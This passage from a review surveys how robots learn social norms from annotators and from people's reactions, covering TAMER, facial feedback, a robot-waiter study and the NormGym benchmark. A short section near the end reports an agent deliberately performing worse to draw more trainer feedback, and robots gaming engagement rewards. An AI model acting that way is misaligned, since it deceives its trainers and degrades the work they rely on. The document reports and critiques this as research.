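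One way to check is to have people judge the same behaviour by a robot and by a human. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* is about what a robot should do when its goals conflict with a person's. Participants saw short videos of an industrial cleaning robot, a small vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot and a human cleaner, all moving towards the viewer. They then judged ways of dealing with the conflict, including waiting silently, as cleaning robots do now. The human always came last, so order could explain part of any difference between the human and the robots. Still, a developer could use a similar design to find out which human norms to keep, and whether they apply equally to a vacuum cleaner and a person-sized machine.

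Annotators may also judge a robot's kindness differently from the people who receive it. *Too good to be true* (2024) found that people reject free gifts from robots because they suspect bad intentions. An annotator who saw only the gift might call it generous.

Friendly gestures are another case. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for others it stayed still. Errors reduced people's trust and the robot's influence on their decisions whether it was expressive or still. When the expressive robot made errors, people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone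 associated with social bonding, rose. The higher a person's level, the less they trusted the robot and the less often they took its advice. The researchers think the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion, though a correlation among so few people can't establish this.

Annotators would probably have marked the interruptions as inappropriate too, so the experiment is not evidence against having remote annotators label errors. It does suggest a problem with scoring gestures and conduct separately and then adding the scores. The nodding robot in the viewpoint study made no mistakes, and its nod may have been welcome for that reason.

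*What's appropriate?!*, an essay on robots in public spaces, asks whether robots should conform to norms that are oppressive or discriminatory. If pedestrians in a neighbourhood routinely make some people step off the pavement, annotators who know the neighbourhood could describe that norm correctly, and a robot trained on their answers would make the same people step off.

### After the first few weeks

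Annotators and the people who meet a robot get used to it differently. In the study by de Heuvel and colleagues, each participant watched 150 robot journeys in about an hour. A pedestrian meeting a delivery robot for the first time has none of that experience, while someone who lives with a robot may have much more, and also has to put up with the inconvenience. An annotator who rates vacuuming as acceptable has judged one occasion, so we can't tell from the label whether they would accept it every evening.

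Most of these comparisons can't separate familiarity from other influences. In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations* (Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues, 2021), the same 29 people evaluated three service robots online and then in a laboratory, so they already knew something about the robots when they met them. In the study by Tsoi and colleagues, people who met the real robot rated its competence at 4.65 in the first task and 5.59 in the second. They may have come to see the robot more favourably within half an hour, but the second task was also different and gave the robot more to do.

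Studies of robots that operate in the same place over time are more relevant. Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues (2017), in *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*, studied how staff and older adults responded to a robot at a facility for people with severe illness and dementia. Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) interviewed 20 passers-by and vendors in communities where Starship delivery robots were already operating. They argue that the usual models of acceptance neglect culture and time. Their two themes were the importance of identity and the importance of community, neither of which an annotator can see in a clip of a robot crossing a pavement.

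Researchers could find out how opinions change by asking the same residents about the same robot behaviours on the first day, after a week and after two months. Annotators could rate recordings of those behaviours at the start. If the residents' ranking of the behaviours moved away from the annotators', the developer would know which labels to replace. If the residents' ratings rose or fell overall but the ranking stayed the same, adjusting a threshold might be enough.

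### Bystanders and children

A robot often inconveniences people other than those who set its goals. *What we learn on the streets* (Dobrosovestnova, 2024) drew on interviews about developing a commercial robot for public spaces, and one of its themes was "People not Users". A pedestrian who steps around a delivery robot hasn't ordered anything from it, so asking only customers would leave out most of the people it meets.

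Researchers can at least see some bystanders' reactions. For *Floor Cleaners as Helper Pets*, researchers filmed residents around a cleaning robot and analysed 37 situations. They counted a reaction as positive if someone smiled at the robot, talked to it or tried to lure it closer, and as neutral if someone noticed it and visibly accepted its presence. A neutral reaction may be all that a cleaning robot's makers should hope for, but many rating scales would record it as a middling score, which implies that the robot could have done better.

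Children are even less likely to be among the judges. The average age was 27 in the viewpoint study, 25 in the study by de Heuvel and colleagues and 21 in the door study. Adult annotators can only guess at how a robot looks and sounds to someone half their height. Lowering the camera in VR would show them a child's view, but not how a child would react to it. Children also do things that annotators may not expect. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (Gao and Huang, 2022) mentions field observations of young children "bullying" a robot, for example by deliberately blocking its way. A dataset of scenes devised by adults might contain no examples of this.

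### What to ask remotely

Remote annotators can reasonably compare behaviours that differ clearly and are fully visible to an onlooker, such as asking for help versus standing silently, or approaching from the side versus straight on. They can also say which norms a community recognises. They are less reliable at judging how close is too close, especially when they view the scene from above, and they are poor at predicting what they would do themselves. None of the studies that compared viewpoints or media deliberately varied noise or time pressure, so there is little evidence that remote labels are reliable for a loud robot in a busy corridor. Annotators also cannot tell from a clip whether someone consented to the robot's presence or has grown tired of it.

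An online study can still show which questions are worth testing in the real location. Hauser and colleagues calculated from their video ratings that 22 live participants would be enough to distinguish the silent robot from the one that turned its head and asked. Distinguishing a robot that only turned its head from one that only asked would take 6,902 participants. A developer could leave the second comparison to annotators, because a mistake about such a small average difference would do little harm, and use the live trials to study distance, noise and repeated visits.

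Malle and colleagues propose a similar sequence for teaching norms. People first correct the system's proposed actions in a game, then meet a simulated robot in VR. The physical robot enters service only when it reliably follows the norms and users can trust it. The viewpoint study suggests that the VR stage should also put the evaluator in the position of the person the robot passes most closely.

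## Can a robot learn from the reactions of people around it?

Unlike annotators, the people who meet a robot can hear it and grow tired of it, and they show this in their reactions. A diner might lean back when a robot waiter comes too close, or a resident might say "not now". A robot that learned from such reactions could correct mistakes in its training labels after deployment. Feedback is explicit when someone means it as a message to the robot, such as a button press or a spoken complaint. It is implicit when the robot has to infer whether someone approves from a cue such as a frown.

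### TAMER

An early method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns from explicit feedback alone. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used it on a wheeled robot called Nexi. The trainer moved an object around the floor and held a remote control with one button for approval (+1) and one for disapproval (−1). Nexi sensed only the object's distance and direction. Every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, it turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still.

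When the trainer presses a button, TAMER first works out which action the press refers to. People take a moment to react, so it assumes that the press is about something that happened 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier and divides the credit among the actions in that period. It then predicts how the trainer would judge each action Nexi could take now. To do this for moving forward, it finds the $k$ most similar situations in which Nexi moved forward and averages their labels $h_i$, giving less weight to less similar situations:

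$$\hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i\left(1-\frac{d_i}{2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ measures how much situation $i$ differs from the present one, from 0 for identical to about 1.4 for the most different. The number $k$ is the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down. Nexi then takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose Nexi has ten examples of moving forward, so $k$ is 3. The closest three have labels of +1, +1 and −1 at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The prediction is $(0.95+0.90-0.75)/3 \approx 0.37$, which is positive and so still indicates approval. If the −1 was entered by mistake, it lowered the prediction but did not change its sign.

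Most reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that an action leads to later. TAMER ignores them, on the assumption that a person who approves of an action has already considered its consequences.

Knox taught Nexi five behaviours by changing only the feedback and how he moved the object. In one, Nexi approached the object and stopped about two feet away, the distance people keep in conversation. Teaching Nexi to go right up to the object took about 27 minutes of active training. But Knox had designed the method himself, and the object, unlike a person, could not be made uncomfortable by how close Nexi came.

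Sessions failed most often because the object had moved out of the tracking cameras' range without Knox noticing, so he was judging Nexi's responses to an object it could no longer detect. The researchers added an alarm that sounded when this happened. A resident who scolds a robot for vacuuming beside a baby has no alarm to show whether the robot detected the baby.

### How people teach

TAMER treats each press as a judgement of what the robot has just done, but people don't always use rewards that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send scores between −1 and +1, and could attach a score to an object. Although the instructions described the scores as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently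 to tell Sophie what to use next. The learning algorithm would have attributed these rewards to whatever Sophie had just done.

People also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8 per cent of each person's rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement.

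This can mislead an algorithm that counts later rewards. Suppose 70 per cent of actions earn +1 and the rest earn −1, for an average of 0.4. Sophie's algorithm multiplied rewards by 0.75 for each step of delay, so carrying on forever would be worth $0.4/(1-0.75) = 1.6$, more than a single +1 for finishing the cake. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring later rewards, but it would still learn to repeat a rude action that someone had praised out of kindness.

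Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on, perhaps because the study paid them according to how well Sophie baked. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam used TAMER to train a character in a Mario game, which has no social content. The feedback they gave by pressing keys increased at first and then fell sharply, and someone at home has even less reason to keep pressing buttons.

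### Reading faces

When people stop pressing buttons, a robot could still get feedback from their faces. The museum researchers filmed the visitors and trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether someone was pressing the key for approval or disapproval. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent for visitors who competed with their companions and believed that the character was also learning from their faces. These visitors moved their faces more, so part of the improvement came from exaggerated expressions.

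In a simulation, the researchers replaced the key presses with the network's predictions. The character learned only slightly better than with random feedback, except in the group with 78 per cent accuracy. The test was easier than real use, because the network only made predictions for moments when someone had pressed a key. A robot must also recognise when an expression has nothing to do with it.

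*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) found that nonverbal reactions can help predict which behaviour people prefer from a partner in a task, and that context improves the predictions. Context matters because the same facial expression can mean different things. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023) applied standard facial models to people doing work-like tasks, and the models gave labels such as "surprise" or negative emotion to people who were only concentrating. A robot waiter with such a model might mistake a customer's concentration on the menu for displeasure and back away.

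### The robot waiter

One experiment followed the whole sequence from annotation to correction in person. For *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* (2022), crowd workers first labelled ways for a robot waiter to approach a customer. The researchers used these labels to pre-train a policy with reinforcement learning. Then 21 people, acting as customers, each met four versions of the robot and completed four tasks with each:

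| Version | How it behaved |
|---|---|
| Control | Chose at random |
| Pre-trained | Followed the policy learned from crowd labels |
| Spoken feedback | Started from that policy and adapted to what the customer said |
| Facial feedback | Started from that policy and adapted to the customer's expression |

Participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and considered their position relative to the customer more appropriate. The robot evidently learned something from the customer that it hadn't learned from the labels. Gunes, who worked on the study, and Churamani report that people liked the spoken version best and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. They conclude that reading emotions isn't enough for a robot with a task to do.

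The advantage on that last rating is unsurprising because only one version used what people said. Participants may also have enjoyed being listened to, whether or not the robot's behaviour improved. A fair test would include a robot that acknowledged each comment without learning from it. The study also had no version that learned from customers without the crowd labels, so we can't tell how much the labels helped.

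### When to ask for feedback

A robot can ask for feedback instead of waiting for it, but people may answer politely. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in a virtual workshop. Forty-four people sorted the contents of crates that a humanoid robot carried back and forth. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. Some could answer whenever they liked, while others received a prompt after every third crate.

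| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share positive | 93% | 78% |

Prompting people produced more answers with no clear increase in mental effort, but volunteered answers corresponded much better to how safe people later said they had felt. People may have answered the prompts more favourably because they appeared just as the robot completed a delivery. The question also made a favourable answer easy, since the robot always stopped before a collision and the distance was therefore in a sense always sufficient.

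The robot did not learn from any of these answers, so the trial compares the quality of the feedback, not the behaviour it would produce. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, but a robot in use would have to interpret such silence.

A review found only 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained robots on real people's feedback and measured the effects on both the robot and the people. Only one of them measured how safe people felt. Many of the studies pre-trained the robot because feedback from people is too scarce to teach a task from scratch.

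### Working out an unfamiliar norm

People also learn norms by watching what happens to others. *NormGym*, the grid world where Li and colleagues tried training a small model on questions about norms, tests whether much stronger models can do this. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a setting such as a café and has to order, sit down or leave. One of 50 hidden norms applies. A norm might close off an area or a door, prescribe when to move, require an oddly shaped queue, or decide who can take which seat. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross marks the offender for one step.

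The newcomer has 200 steps to observe and act, recording its best guess at the norm as it goes. Its final guess then stays fixed during new episodes, where it must complete its task without breaking the norm. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in the setting where it learned and in an unfamiliar one.

| Newcomer | Same setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
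| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Four small open models | 0.0 to 3.3 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |

A model that waits its turn in an ordinary queue may have learned to do so from the people around it or from its training text. It can learn an invented norm only from the people around it, because no training text would mention that people in this café queue in a zigzag. The researchers also arranged every test so that the shortest route broke the norm. A planner that ignored norms therefore completed every task but never succeeded, because success also required following the norm.

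GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The human figure overstates typical performance because it uses the best performance on each of 25 norms rather than the average.

Models learned most from breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty, and dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or along with learning from their own mistakes. Training the small model didn't fix its weakness at learning from others, and a robot with the same weakness would have to offend people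 in each new household to learn its norms.

### Weak signals and real mistakes

A frown is less immediate, less public and less reliable than the red cross in *NormGym*, which is never wrong. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) reports that people look, speak and move more when a robot makes a mistake, but that these signals can cause false alarms when the robot doesn't know the context. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model detected a robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements. The model did worse when the robot broke a social norm, and some people did not see this as a breach. Reactions may therefore be least informative about the behaviour that appropriateness labels are meant to capture.

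False alarms matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose a robot breaks a norm in 5 of every 100 encounters, and its detector catches 70 per cent of these breaches but also flags 20 per cent of harmless encounters. Every 100 encounters will then produce, on average, 3.5 correct alarms and 19 false ones. A robot that learned from every alarm would mostly be learning to avoid good behaviour.

Researchers can also reward a robot for producing a particular reaction. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists robots rewarded for people's smiles, laughter or engagement, and the museum guide in *Learning on the Job* (2022) learned to maximise visitors' engagement. That is a reasonable goal for a guide, but a household robot could earn the same reward by telling jokes instead of clearing the table, or by getting in the way. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe an experiment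 in which an agent deliberately performed worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. This brought it more feedback but hurt its performance. A robot rewarded for attention could learn to do this by itself.

A robot's appearance might distort reactions too. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) is a pilot study of whether people give different feedback to a robot they find cute. If people are more lenient with a cute robot, they will praise it for poor work.

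Reading faces also requires a camera pointed at everyone in the room, including guests who never agreed to take part. Gunes and Churamani point out that privacy and ethical concerns make facial data from children and older people harder to obtain, so models work less well for these groups. Collecting more of their data would make the models fairer but reduce their privacy. Recording brain signals is even more intrusive. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals to train a simulated arm to move objects around obstacles. This worked about as well as training with a detailed handwritten reward, but the task had no social content.

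A robot that accurately learns one person's preferences may still behave inappropriately toward someone else. If a host laughs whenever the robot interrupts, the robot may learn to interrupt the host's guests too. A separate preference model for each person would help with residents, but not with first-time guests, whose reactions the robot has never observed.

### Keeping the learning within limits

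Labels collected in advance can give a robot a starting point and also limit what it may learn later. The robot waiter began with a policy based on crowd labels, but later feedback could still teach it behaviour the crowd would have rejected. A stricter design would let the robot adapt only among actions that annotators had accepted. A customer could then teach the waiter to stand further away or speak less, but not to push past other diners. These limits would also reflect the annotators' mistakes, so people would need a way to challenge them.

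Slow updates protect against a single odd reaction. Let the robot's estimate of how much people approve of an action be $r$, and let each new reaction $h$ change it by a fraction $\eta$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,r + \eta\,h$$

Suppose the estimate for interrupting a conversation is −0.5 and a guest applauds, giving a reaction of +1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate rises to +0.25 and the robot expects approval. With $\eta = 0.05$, it rises only to about −0.43, and it would take eight rounds of applause in a row to make it positive. But the lower $\eta$ would also make the robot slow to respond to genuine complaints. Since people tend to give too much praise, a developer could let complaints change the estimate faster than praise does. For immediate danger, Knox and colleagues gave the trainer a button that stopped Nexi and switched off learning.

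Words can replace much of the guesswork, because a resident who says "don't come in while the door is closed" tells a robot far more than one who glares at it. Customers preferred the waiter that responded to speech, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed invented norms well once it knew them. Kim and colleagues reversed the household rules in 11 episodes of their benchmark and found that models sometimes followed the new rules, even though these went against custom.

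Spoken corrections can still mislead a robot as they accumulate. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in their own words. The paper's method kept working well over a series of corrections, while the comparison methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features of the scene.

People often mix instruction with evaluation, such as praise and criticism, so a robot should be able to learn from both. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated teachers in a small grid containing prohibited rooms. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the agent reach its goal. A mix of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation gave the best compromise. Human teachers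 may be less consistent than the simulated ones.

Hsiung and colleagues also suggest that a robot could ask people to resolve their disagreements. The robot would first have to notice a disagreement, which the systems trained on MannersDB+ could hardly do. Because people readily approve when prompted, a robot might learn more by asking "Should I have waited?" than "Was that all right?"
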